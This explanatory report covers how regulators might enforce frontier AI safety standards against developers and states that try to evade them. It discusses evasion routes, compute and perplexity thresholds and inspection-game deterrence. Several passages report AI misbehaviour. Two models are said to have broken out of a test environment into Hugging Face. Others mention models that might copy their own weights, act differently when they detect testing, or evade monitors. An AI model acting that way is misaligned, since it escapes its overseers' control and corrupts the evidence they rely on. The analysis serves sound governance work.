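# Enforcing AI Safety Standards Against a Party That May Evade Them

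## What AI safety standards require and how a party can evade them

AI safety standards are rules about how companies and governments develop, test, secure and release artificial intelligence. Legislatures can set them by statute, states by treaty, and companies by publishing their own commitments. Nearly all are new. California became the first American state to pass such a law in September 2025. Nearly all are meant for the few organisations that build the most capable systems. These organisations know far more about their own work than any regulator does. They also compete hard, so one that quietly breaks a rule may get months ahead of one that follows it. Evasion means breaking a standard while appearing to comply, or arranging matters so that the standard does not apply.

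In all of these rules, the developer is the company or state body that trains a model. Training means running huge amounts of data through a program and adjusting, step by step, the numbers that determine how the program turns an input into an output. Those numbers are called the model weights. They are stored in files, and a thief who copies the files effectively has the model without having paid to train it.

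A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Capability is hard to measure in advance, so lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). California's law, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later rounds of training. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR, gives the EU threshold as 10^25, ten times lower. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train is therefore above the EU threshold but below California's. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach California's threshold. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need a little under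 four months, so nobody crosses it by accident.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Evaluators might ask the model for help with the steps of making a pathogen and have experts grade the answers, or give it a simulated company network and see whether it breaks in. How much they learn depends on what the developer lets them see. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) points out that outside evaluators usually get only "black box" access, meaning they can put questions to the model and read the replies but cannot inspect the weights, the algorithms or the training data.

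### What the standards demand

Risk assessment comes first in most of them. The developer has to work out which disasters its model could contribute to, and what it will do if the danger turns out to be real. In the EU the details are in a Code of Practice, a document that explains how a developer can comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Developers who sign the Code must assess four kinds of risk:

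- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of control over the model

California's list overlaps heavily with this one, though manipulation is not on it.

Signatories of the Code are supposed to have independent outside evaluators test each new frontier model before release, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. Kodama and Chen note that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access. Where security allows, that access may include a version of the model with most of its guardrails removed. Testing this version is useful because a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still be able to explain how to build one, and someone may later find a way around the refusal.

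Security rules protect the model's weights. The Code requires a developer to name the attackers it means to keep out, including at least insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. It counts the model itself as a possible insider, in case the model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. The minimum leaves out hackers working for foreign governments, which is a large omission if the weights are as valuable as developers think.

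Incident reports have deadlines. Signatories have two days to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. California allows fifteen days for most incidents and 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. New York's law will allow 72 hours when it takes effect.

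Limits on training are the least common requirement. The compute thresholds in California and the EU determine who has duties, but they don't cap the size of the models anyone may train. Most existing limits are ones that companies set for themselves. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that the company's pacing "includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A binding limit would also be unusually hard to check. Outsiders can at least query a model once it is on sale, but a data centre doing a forbidden training run looks from the outside like any other busy data centre.

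### Setting a rule, verifying it, enforcing it

Writing a rule is a separate job from verification, which means gathering evidence that gives one party justified confidence that another is complying. Enforcement includes verification and adds consequences for whoever broke the rule. Different people usually do these jobs, with different budgets, and doing only one of them well can easily achieve nothing.

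The White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary pledge by six AI and chip companies, contains an example of a badly written rule. The companies promised "robust internal controls", but even an inspector with full access to a company's systems could not find it in breach of that promise, because nobody has settled what falls short of robust.

A clear rule without verification can put the developers who follow it at a disadvantage. Suppose two developers each promise to hold a new model back for a month of testing. One does, while the other releases immediately and reports that the tests went fine. If nobody can tell the difference, the rule has given the dishonest developer a month's lead. Harack, who studies international AI governance at Oxford, makes the same point about whole industries: without robust evidence of compliance, someone can break the rules in secret for a competitive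 advantage. Some rules need very little verification. Harack's example is a parent checking that a child has brushed their teeth, where the evidence is hard to fake. Nuclear arms control needs a great deal, because a state's arsenal is secret and the state may try to mislead anyone who checks. Harack considers AI closer to arms control, which seems right for anything that happens before release.

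Take away the consequences, finally, and verification produces only knowledge. A developer that gets caught and keeps the profit has little reason to stop.

The EU's duties for makers of general-purpose AI models applied from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year, as 高 (2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In July 2026, shortly before that year ended, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. This is weak evidence of how the new powers will work, because they had not yet begun. Staffing may be better evidence. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*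 (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people, which is few for overseeing the largest technology companies in the world.

California divides the work differently. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes a scheme in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the claims. The advantage is that people who understand the technology write the detailed rules, though they are also writing rules for themselves.

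### Who might evade

A company under domestic law is the easiest party to deal with. Its offices, bank accounts and employees are within reach of a court, and some of those employees may report evasion. Its motive for evading is ordinary, such as wanting to avoid slow tests when a rival is about to release. It may also have good reasons for secrecy unrelated to evasion, since a competitor who learned its methods would save a lot of money.

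A regulator can't use any of these levers on a company outside its reach, but the company may have customers in the regulator's market. According to 高, providers based outside the EU come under the AI Act if they supply AI systems to the European market, or if organisations in the EU use the output. This gives the EU leverage over a developer in Shenzhen or San Francisco that wants European business, but almost none over one that doesn't.

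Standards are harder still to enforce against a state bound by a treaty. No higher court can seize its assets, and it controls who enters the country. Other states can watch it, complain, and retaliate. Even a state that complies has reason to turn inspectors away because, as Harack observes, states fear that others will exploit what they learn about weak points in military and industrial systems. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of a violation, which makes it easier for a state that is violating the treaty to hide it. Domestic law may not cover a government's own projects either. California's law, for example, excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

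Even if no person is trying to evade the standards, a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it, leading an honest developer to report a misleading result.

### Five routes of evasion

A party that wants to escape a standard can lie about its compliance, game the test, hide what it is doing, leave, or get the rule changed. The examples below are invented.

| Route | Example | Check that answers it |
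|---|---|---|
| Making a false statement | A developer announces that it finished its bioweapon tests before release, having skipped half of them | An auditor compares the statement with internal records, and the law punishes the lie |
| Gaming the test | A developer gets hold of the questions and trains its model on them | Evaluators keep the questions secret, change them, and test again without warning |
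| Hiding activity | A developer trains a second model in a data centre that it never reported | Investigators search for undeclared activity, using chip sales, power use and informants |
| Moving out of jurisdiction | A company shifts its training to a subsidiary in a country with no standard | Regulators tie the duty to selling in their market and work with regulators abroad |
| Rewriting or exiting the rule | A company loosens its published limit a week before its new model would cross it | The law sets a minimum that the company cannot alter, and every change needs public notice |

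Lying, gaming and hiding are breaches that look like compliance, but moving away or changing the rule can be entirely legal, leaving nothing to prosecute. Enforcement therefore can't rely only on catching violators, and some of the work has to happen when the standard is drafted.

A developer can game a test without making a false statement, because the score it publishes is real. Harack describes how a party that knows the content of a test in advance can "teach to the test", keeping to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. An auditor who only compares the published score with the internal record will not detect this, because the two will match.

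A party can also defeat a good auditor by hiding activity. Auditors and evaluators start with the models, logs and buildings the party shows them, so however thorough they are, they will not find a training run that appears in none of the documents. Someone has to check, using information from outside the party's disclosures, whether the declared activity accounts for all the chips.

A developer can sometimes avoid a jurisdiction's rules without moving. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer that sells a weaker model and keeps its strongest one for its own researchers may therefore be able to keep the stronger model outside the Act's duties for general-purpose models. How far this exclusion extends will depend on how the AI Office interprets the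 definition. California's law does cover internal use, but there it mainly requires large developers to assess the risk and send summaries to the state.

A company that wrote its own safety framework can usually rewrite the rules in it. In California, a large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. This lets readers see that a limit has changed but doesn't prevent the change. Illinois has gone further and will require yearly outside audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, welcomed this as making companies prove their safety steps. But the auditors will measure each company against its own framework, which catches a developer that breaks its promises but does much less about one that promised very little.

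A party will tend to use whichever route is easiest, so blocking one shifts evasion to the others. If a regulator tests declared models more strictly but doesn't search for undeclared ones, developers have a reason to declare less. They also have a reason to train abroad if a country imposes heavy obligations without tying them to access to its market. A regulator with a small staff cannot block all five routes, so it has to judge which one the party in question is most likely to use.

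### Which standards bind whom in December 2026

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states, and so far only California's law is in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties do not apply until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm regards the three statutes together as a de facto national standard, which is a fair description of where things are heading but premature as of December 2026.

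The federal government relies on pledges. President Trump called the White House accord "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce it. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a framework under which companies may also submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, including the only ones that are currently binding on anyone.

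In the EU, the AI Act's safety duties apply to any company that used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed there, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. Signing the Code of Practice is optional. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that do not comply with the duties.

No treaty limits frontier AI, so a government can train the most powerful model in the world without breaking any international agreement on AI. Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety in September 2026, but it remained a proposal (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). The United States and China agreed that month to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. In October, Singapore's prime minister suggested an international pilot for reporting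 AI incidents (AsiaOne, 2026, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*).

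## Writing a standard that an outsider can check

A promise to maintain "robust internal controls" or "manage catastrophic risk" is too vague for anyone to show that a developer broke it. To make such an aim enforceable, drafters have to replace it with claims that evidence could show to be false. They can test a rule by asking what an inspector would have to find to conclude that the developer broke it, and rewrite the rule if nobody can describe such a finding.

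The statement that a developer "manages" its model's risks combines several claims: the developer knows which disasters the model might contribute to, has measured how large that contribution is, has decided beforehand what result would be too dangerous, and will hold the model back if it gets that result. Each of these could be false while the others are true, so a checkable standard has to state them separately.

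### Rewriting a vague commitment

Suppose a company promises to "carefully assess whether our models could help people make biological weapons, and apply appropriate safeguards". A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes a test that could replace the words "carefully assess". Novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and the evaluators measure how much the model raises the success rate. With that test, the promise could become something like this (the details are invented):

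> Before anyone outside the company can use Model M, an outside evaluator will recruit 1,000 people with no laboratory training to attempt the same harmless stand-in for making a pathogen. Half, chosen at random, will have help from a version of M that does not refuse dangerous requests. The company will release M only if the 95% confidence interval for the increase in the success rate lies entirely below 10 percentage points. The head of safety, named in this document, will sign the result by 1 March 2027. The company will keep the tested weights, the group assignments, every transcript and the grading sheets for five years.

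An inspector can now describe a violation, such as a release date that comes before the signature, transcripts that cover 300 people, or groups that are not random. Anyone can check the release date, but the grading sheets would be useful to a real attacker, so only a regulator or an auditor should see them.

The wording of the threshold determines who bears the uncertainty in a trial's results. Suppose 20% of people succeed without the model and 24% succeed with it. With 500 people in each group, the confidence interval for the increase runs from about −1 to 9 points, and the company may release. With 50 in each group, the same percentages give an interval from about −12 to 20 points, and it may not. If the clause instead blocked release only when the evaluator could prove an increase, the company could release after the small trial and would have a good reason to keep its trials small.

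A precise clause can still set the wrong requirement. The stand-in might leave out the hardest step of making a real pathogen. The clause also allows the company's staff to use M before the test, so a drafter worried about internal use would have to set an earlier deadline.

### Four things a rule can target

The clause about Model M targets a measured capability. A rule can also target what goes into a model, the procedure a developer follows, or what happens in the world afterwards.

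| Target | Example | Ease of checking | Ease of gaming | Closeness to the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Duties begin at 10^26 operations of training compute | Fairly easy, given the computing records | Hard for a declared training run, though better algorithms get more out of the same compute | Distant |
| Procedures | Outsiders test each new model before release | Easy, since the records either exist or don't | Easy, since a company can take every step and take it badly | Depends on the procedure |
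| Measured capabilities | The model helps novices by less than 10 points | Hard, since it takes the model, experts and time | Moderate, since a model may do worse in a test than in use | Close |
| Outcomes | Nobody steals the weights | Easy if the harm is public, hard if only the developer sees it | Moderate, mostly by keeping quiet | As close as possible, but too late to prevent the harm |

Training compute appeals to lawmakers because it is a single number that developers can estimate before training starts, but it is quickly going out of date. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

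This matters in California because the state's law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26. A developer comes under the law once it has begun training a single model of that size. But the duty to report incidents, as Kodama and Chen quote it, covers only those involving the developer's "frontier models", so incidents with a smaller but more capable model can fall outside it. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident unregulated. Since June, Anthropic has proposed 10^25 instead. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because it trains more efficiently, a reason that also makes the company look good.

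The disclosure covers only most Claude models, and a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the largest ones may well have used more compute. Still, the post's main worry seems right: if frontier models need this little compute, agreements that monitor only the biggest computing clusters will miss more than their designers expected.

Rules about procedures are easier to write, which is probably why existing laws contain so many of them. But a developer can follow them and learn nothing. For example, it could give outside evaluators the twenty business days that the EU's Code recommends, but so little computing power that they finish only a tenth of their tests. The Code tries to prevent this by also calling for adequate compute, staff and documentation, but someone then has to decide what is adequate.

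Outcomes would be the best thing for a standard to regulate if the worst ones were survivable. A rule that applies only after a catastrophe can't prevent the first one, so outcome rules work mainly for smaller failures that give warning, such as a theft of weights or a model that gets around its developer's controls. For most purposes, a standard needs several targets. It can use compute to determine which developers have duties, require procedures to make sure that someone checks for problems, and use measured capabilities to determine when a release has to wait.

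### California's self-written rules

SB 53 is mostly a procedural law. Its fuller duties apply to large developers, meaning those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company assesses catastrophic risk, works with third parties and secures its model weights. The company must also publish the results of those risk assessments. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework.

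Before SB 53, several developers had published voluntary safety policies, but little happened to a company that ignored its own. The law's last duty makes each company's policy enforceable against it, and the legislature didn't have to decide how to test a model for biological risk.

It also gives companies a reason to be vague. If one developer puts the clause about 1,000 novices in its framework and another writes that it "considers biological risks where appropriate", only the first can ever be in breach. New York's law counters this incentive by requiring more detail than California's. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues lists the right level of detail among the choices California still faces in implementing its law.

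Ziosi and colleagues argue for a "trust but verify" design, in which companies choose their own practices and public bodies check their claims. Their case starts from a dilemma about evidence. AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 should ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step and say that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. Some of them have since moved to organizations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic and the California office that receives incident reports, though this doesn't refute their argument.

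The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued against the design in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). ARI agreed that the law was a good first step for California but objected that it provides no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and its attorney general's suspicions, so ARI expected enforcement only in fairly egregious cases.

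ARI also objected that SB 53 sets no minimum. A company could comply by writing that it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. It could drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. If it found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market, the law would not require it to reduce that risk.

The best reply to the complaint about minimums is about timing. A legislature that had written technical minimums in 2025 would probably have got some of them wrong, and McCandlish's figures suggest that even the legislature's compute threshold became outdated within about a year. ARI preferred a New York bill that required "reasonable" safety protocols, but "reasonable" is about as hard to check as "robust" until a court or an agency defines it. According to Kodama and Chen, the law New York eventually adopted is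 quite similar to California's, apart from faster incident reports and more detailed frameworks. ARI's better suggestion is that an agency should turn the practices companies already follow into formal minimums and update them over time.

The complaint about verification still holds if the purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence for later laws. Somebody has to check that evidence now, or the later laws will rest on whatever the companies chose to report. Both sides can cite the expert report that California commissioned before the law. That report first set out "trust but verify", and it warned that transparency alone is insufficient, with the tobacco industry as its example. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will provide some of this checking.

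### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a very different kind of standard, with a single number at its centre. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every point it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Perplexity measures how well it does this on real text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, its fourth root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average the model did as well as someone choosing blindly among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

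Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, instead. In base two, these models have losses of 2 bits and 1 bit per token. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Those numbers must be losses, since perplexity cannot go below 1.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a huge amount of text. If so, the quality of the predictor is a good general measure of progress. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

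Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November and called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They argued that without shared rules cautious developers fall behind, and said that OpenAI's own pause in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a developer that crossed it. The condition for lifting a limit, that people understand a model "well enough", is also too vague for a regulator to check, even one that can measure loss precisely.

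Developers' loss figures are hard to compare because each developer measures loss on its own data and cuts text into tokens in its own way. If a model's total loss on a sentence is 8 bits, a developer that cuts the sentence into four tokens reports 2 bits per token, and one that cuts it into eight reports 1 bit, although the prediction is equally good. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both developers the same figure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for testing every developer.

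*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a lower perplexity doesn't always mean a more accurate model. For example, a model that gives the correct token a 90% probability nine times out of ten and 0.01% the tenth time has a perplexity of about 2.8. Another model gives the correct token 45% every time, but in three cases out of ten it gives a wrong token 50%. Its perplexity is lower, about 2.2, even though its top guess is right less often.

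Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered OpenAI on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these drawbacks in full.

The main problem with a limit based on loss is that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. It measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts tasks such as writing code, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures, which use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. The OpenAI models GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses between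 about 0.902 and 0.904, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A rule against losses below 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also objects that a developer can make its loss look worse without making the model any weaker. Companies usually want their models to do well on tests, but under a cap they would want the raw model to do badly. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token containing one, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick. If a developer instead used an unusual way of splitting text into tokens, or a training objective other than predicting the next token, an auditor might not be able to tell whether it was cheating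 or doing research. Larsen and colleagues conclude that auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence of how much progress would continue under a cap. It studied 19 reasoning models with public weights. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best public models overall. On those figures, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 75% of the normal speed, and Ivanov says the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models. A real cap would also move money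 and talent into reinforcement learning, so the slowdown could easily be smaller.

The proposal still has some value. Kaplan considers loss a far better measure of capability than training compute, which the law uses now. Larsen and colleagues would support even the simple version if a reasonable third party judged compliance, partly because developers could amend a flawed standard later. Their position seems right, as long as nobody treats the first version as enough.

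Kaplan wrote of being "eager to collaborate on shared measures for pacing" and published Anthropic's loss curve in return for OpenAI's. In place of a single cap, Kaplan suggests a capability score taken after all training is finished, direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already provided a snapshot of related numbers from inside the company, including how much of its research is done by AI. Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the developers and verify the figures. Auditors would need that access because the lowest point on Anthropic's curve belongs to a system that Anthropic uses internally and has not released.

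## Working out how much checking and how large a penalty deter evasion

Even when outsiders can check whether a developer meets a standard, the developer may break it and hope that nobody looks. Some developers comply out of conscience or concern for their reputation. For the rest, the decision depends on what they would gain from the violation, how likely anyone is to notice, and what the consequences would be. Economists and mathematicians have studied this calculation since the 1960s, mostly as it applies to criminals, tax evaders and nuclear powers. A safety regulator can use their results to estimate how often it must inspect and how large a penalty it must be able to impose.

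Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, proposed that people commit an offence when they expect to benefit more from it than from any other use of the same time and money. In this account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but different things to gain and lose. The account is crude for most burglaries but probably fits companies better, since they can pay lawyers and accountants to work out the odds in advance.

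### The deterrence condition

Suppose a developer can gain an amount g by breaking a rule, perhaps by releasing a model a month before finishing its tests. An inspector examines that release with probability x. An inspection finds the violation with probability d, so the chance of getting caught is x times d. A developer that gets caught loses the gain and also pays a penalty F. On average, evasion therefore earns:

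(1 − xd) × g − xd × F

Compliance earns zero by comparison. Evasion stops paying when the expression above is zero or less, which means that xd × (g + F) is at least g. Dividing both sides gives the inspection rate that the regulator needs:

x ≥ g / (d × (g + F))

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, reaches the same result for a state under an arms control treaty. The state complies if the probability of detection is greater than the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty.

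Since x is a probability, it can't be more than 1. If the formula gives a larger number, the developer will evade even if an inspector examines every release.

Suppose a violation is worth $500 million to a developer and an inspection catches it half the time. With a penalty of $1 million, about the size of California's largest fine for a single violation, the formula gives a required inspection probability of 500 / (0.5 × 501), or about 2, which is impossible. Even a developer that knew an inspector was coming would commit the violation, because it would have an even chance of keeping $500 million or paying $1 million. With a penalty of $900 million, the formula gives 500 / (0.5 × 1,400), or about 0.71. Inspecting slightly more than five releases in seven would then deter the violation, since the developer is indifferent at exactly that rate.

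All this assumes that the regulator can take away the gain from evasion, which is sometimes possible, at least in part. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of whether a company has removed people's data from a trained AI system. In that model, a company that fails the audit pays a fine and also has to remove the data, which leaves it with a worse product. But a regulator can't take back a month's lead over a rival, or what the developer's researchers learned from a forbidden training run.

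If the developer keeps the gain, evasion earns g − xdF, and deterrence requires xdF to be at least g. With the $900 million penalty and inspections that catch half of violations, even constant inspection produces an average penalty of only $450 million, less than the $500 million gain. If inspections catch 90% of violations, an inspection rate of about 0.62 is enough to deter evasion.

| Penalty | What happens to the gain | Chance that an inspection finds the violation | Inspection rate needed |
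|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Lost | 0.5 | 2.00 (impossible) |
| $900 million | Lost | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| $900 million | Kept | 0.5 | 1.11 (impossible) |
| $900 million | Kept | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| $900 million | Lost | 0.9 | 0.40 |

Whether a regulator should worry more about detection or the size of the penalty depends on how much a violator stands to gain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from a similar calculation for Indian data-protection law that fines are already large enough and that deterrence depends on the regulator's ability to detect breaches. In its example, complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while a breach that the authorities detect and punish costs it 2.5 billion in fines and another billion in lost reputation. The company therefore complies if the yearly chance of such a breach is above 2.9%. The conclusion follows when the gain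 is a small fraction of the fine. If a frontier developer expects a violation to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the penalty may be too small to deter it, however many inspectors the regulator hires.

### How often an inspection finds what is there

Regulators choose x, but d depends largely on access and skill. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) explains why d is likely to be well below 1. The regulator usually has to prove the violation, and with only black-box access it has to judge the model on a limited sample of answers, so a model that fails on one sample may pass on another.

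The regulator also doesn't know d, because the violations its inspectors miss don't appear in its statistics. It could estimate d by having a cooperative developer plant some violations and counting how many the inspectors find. If they find 10 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 30% to 70%. With the $900 million penalty and the gain lost, an inspection rate of 0.51 is enough if d is 70%, but no rate is enough if d is 30%. So a regulator that wants to rely on the formula needs many more than 20 trials, or a larger margin in the penalty.

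Making inspectors more suspicious raises d but also leads them to accuse more innocent developers. Avenhaus includes these false alarms in the calculation. A developer has less reason to comply if it may be punished anyway. Suppose that inspections wrongly find a violation in 10% of compliant developers, who then pay the full $900 million. The required inspection rate rises from 0.71 to 0.82. With 25% false alarms, it exceeds 1, so even inspecting every developer would not deter evasion. An appeal that clears innocent developers therefore improves deterrence as well as fairness, provided it doesn't also clear the guilty.

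A single value of d can also mislead, because evaders tend to take the easiest route. A verification system's overall chance of detecting a violation is therefore approximately its chance on the route where detection is least likely, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Suppose inspectors catch 90% of violations in declared data centres and 20% of those in secret ones. A developer that can use either will use a secret one, so the regulator should set d to 0.2. The formula then gives an inspection rate of about 1.8, even with the $900 million penalty.

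The paper adds that this simple version leaves out the cost of taking each route, which may be large. If building and hiding the data centre costs $300 million, a successful violation leaves the developer only $200 million better off, and the required rate drops back to 0.71. Controls on chip sales or tip-offs from suppliers can therefore help even if they never expose a secret data centre, as long as they make building one more expensive.

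### Random visits at a published rate

The formula treats x as a fixed number, but a developer will try to predict when the inspector comes. If inspections take place every December, the developer can break the rules in March. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study decisions that depend on what an opponent does, call this problem the inspection game. Work on it began with *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written for the RAND Corporation. In the paper's model, the inspector may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests, and has to decide which ones.

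von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives general formulas for the game. Suppose an inspector has one visit to use in twelve months. The developer wants to commit one violation, which takes a month, and only a visit in that month will reveal it. Getting caught costs as much as success would earn. The inspector's best plan is to give each of the first eleven months a 1-in-13 chance of a visit and the last month a 2-in-13 chance. The last month gets more weight because the developer can see when the visit has happened, and after that it can do what it likes until the end of the year.

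Even against the best plan, the developer can expect to make about 85% of what an undetected violation would earn. If the inspector has six visits, that falls to about 18%. It never reaches zero while there are fewer visits than months, since the developer can always wait and hope that the visits run out early. A regulator should therefore avoid a yearly quota of visits that a developer can count down. It can also require developers to keep records, so that a visit in December can reveal a violation in March. Von Stengel's model has no such records, so it overstates what a developer can expect to gain from a violation when the training run leaves logs, but it is about right when the developer can delete them.

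A regulator can disclose how often it inspects while keeping the dates secret. Suppose an inspection costs the regulator $5 million, catching a violation is worth $100 million to it, and an inspection catches a violation half the time when there is one. If developers nearly always comply, inspecting costs more than it is worth, so the regulator will cut back. Developers notice and evade more, until inspecting is worthwhile again. The two sides settle where developers evade 10% of the time, because an inspection is then worth an average of 10% × 0.5 × $100 million = $5 million, the same as it costs.

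The regulator can do better by announcing an inspection rate in advance and committing to it, while choosing the occasions at random. The mathematician Michael Maschler showed this in the 1960s, and Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, call it inspector leadership. If the rate is at or slightly above the one in the deterrence condition, the developer's best response is to comply every time. The regulator inspects about as often as before, but the developer no longer commits violations. In von Stengel's version, where the number of inspections is limited, the developer complies as long as any remain.

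An announced inspection rate deters evasion only if the developer believes the regulator will keep to it, and the regulator will be tempted not to. Once everyone complies, inspectors find no violations, and their jobs look easy to cut. Avenhaus reports that in 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. He points out that if inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would pay and the inspectors would collect no fines. He also suspects that habitual fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors. A safety regulator could guard against both problems by setting the inspection rate in law and choosing the dates by public lottery, with the result kept sealed until the inspectors arrive.

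### Whether certainty or severity deters more

A regulator can try to deter more violations by catching more violators or by punishing them more harshly. Harsher punishment looks cheaper, because inspectors need salaries, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another. A party that cares only about its average loss treats a 50% chance of losing $1 billion and a 1% chance of losing $50 billion as equally bad. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy against such parties, in theory, is to check almost nobody and impose enormous punishments.

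Becker also saw that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very high, so raising it can make convictions rarer or more expensive to get. Rare but severe punishment also falls on a few unlucky offenders while the rest escape. With AI, a government that depends on a developer's models may also be unwilling to bankrupt it over one skipped test, and the developer may well know this.

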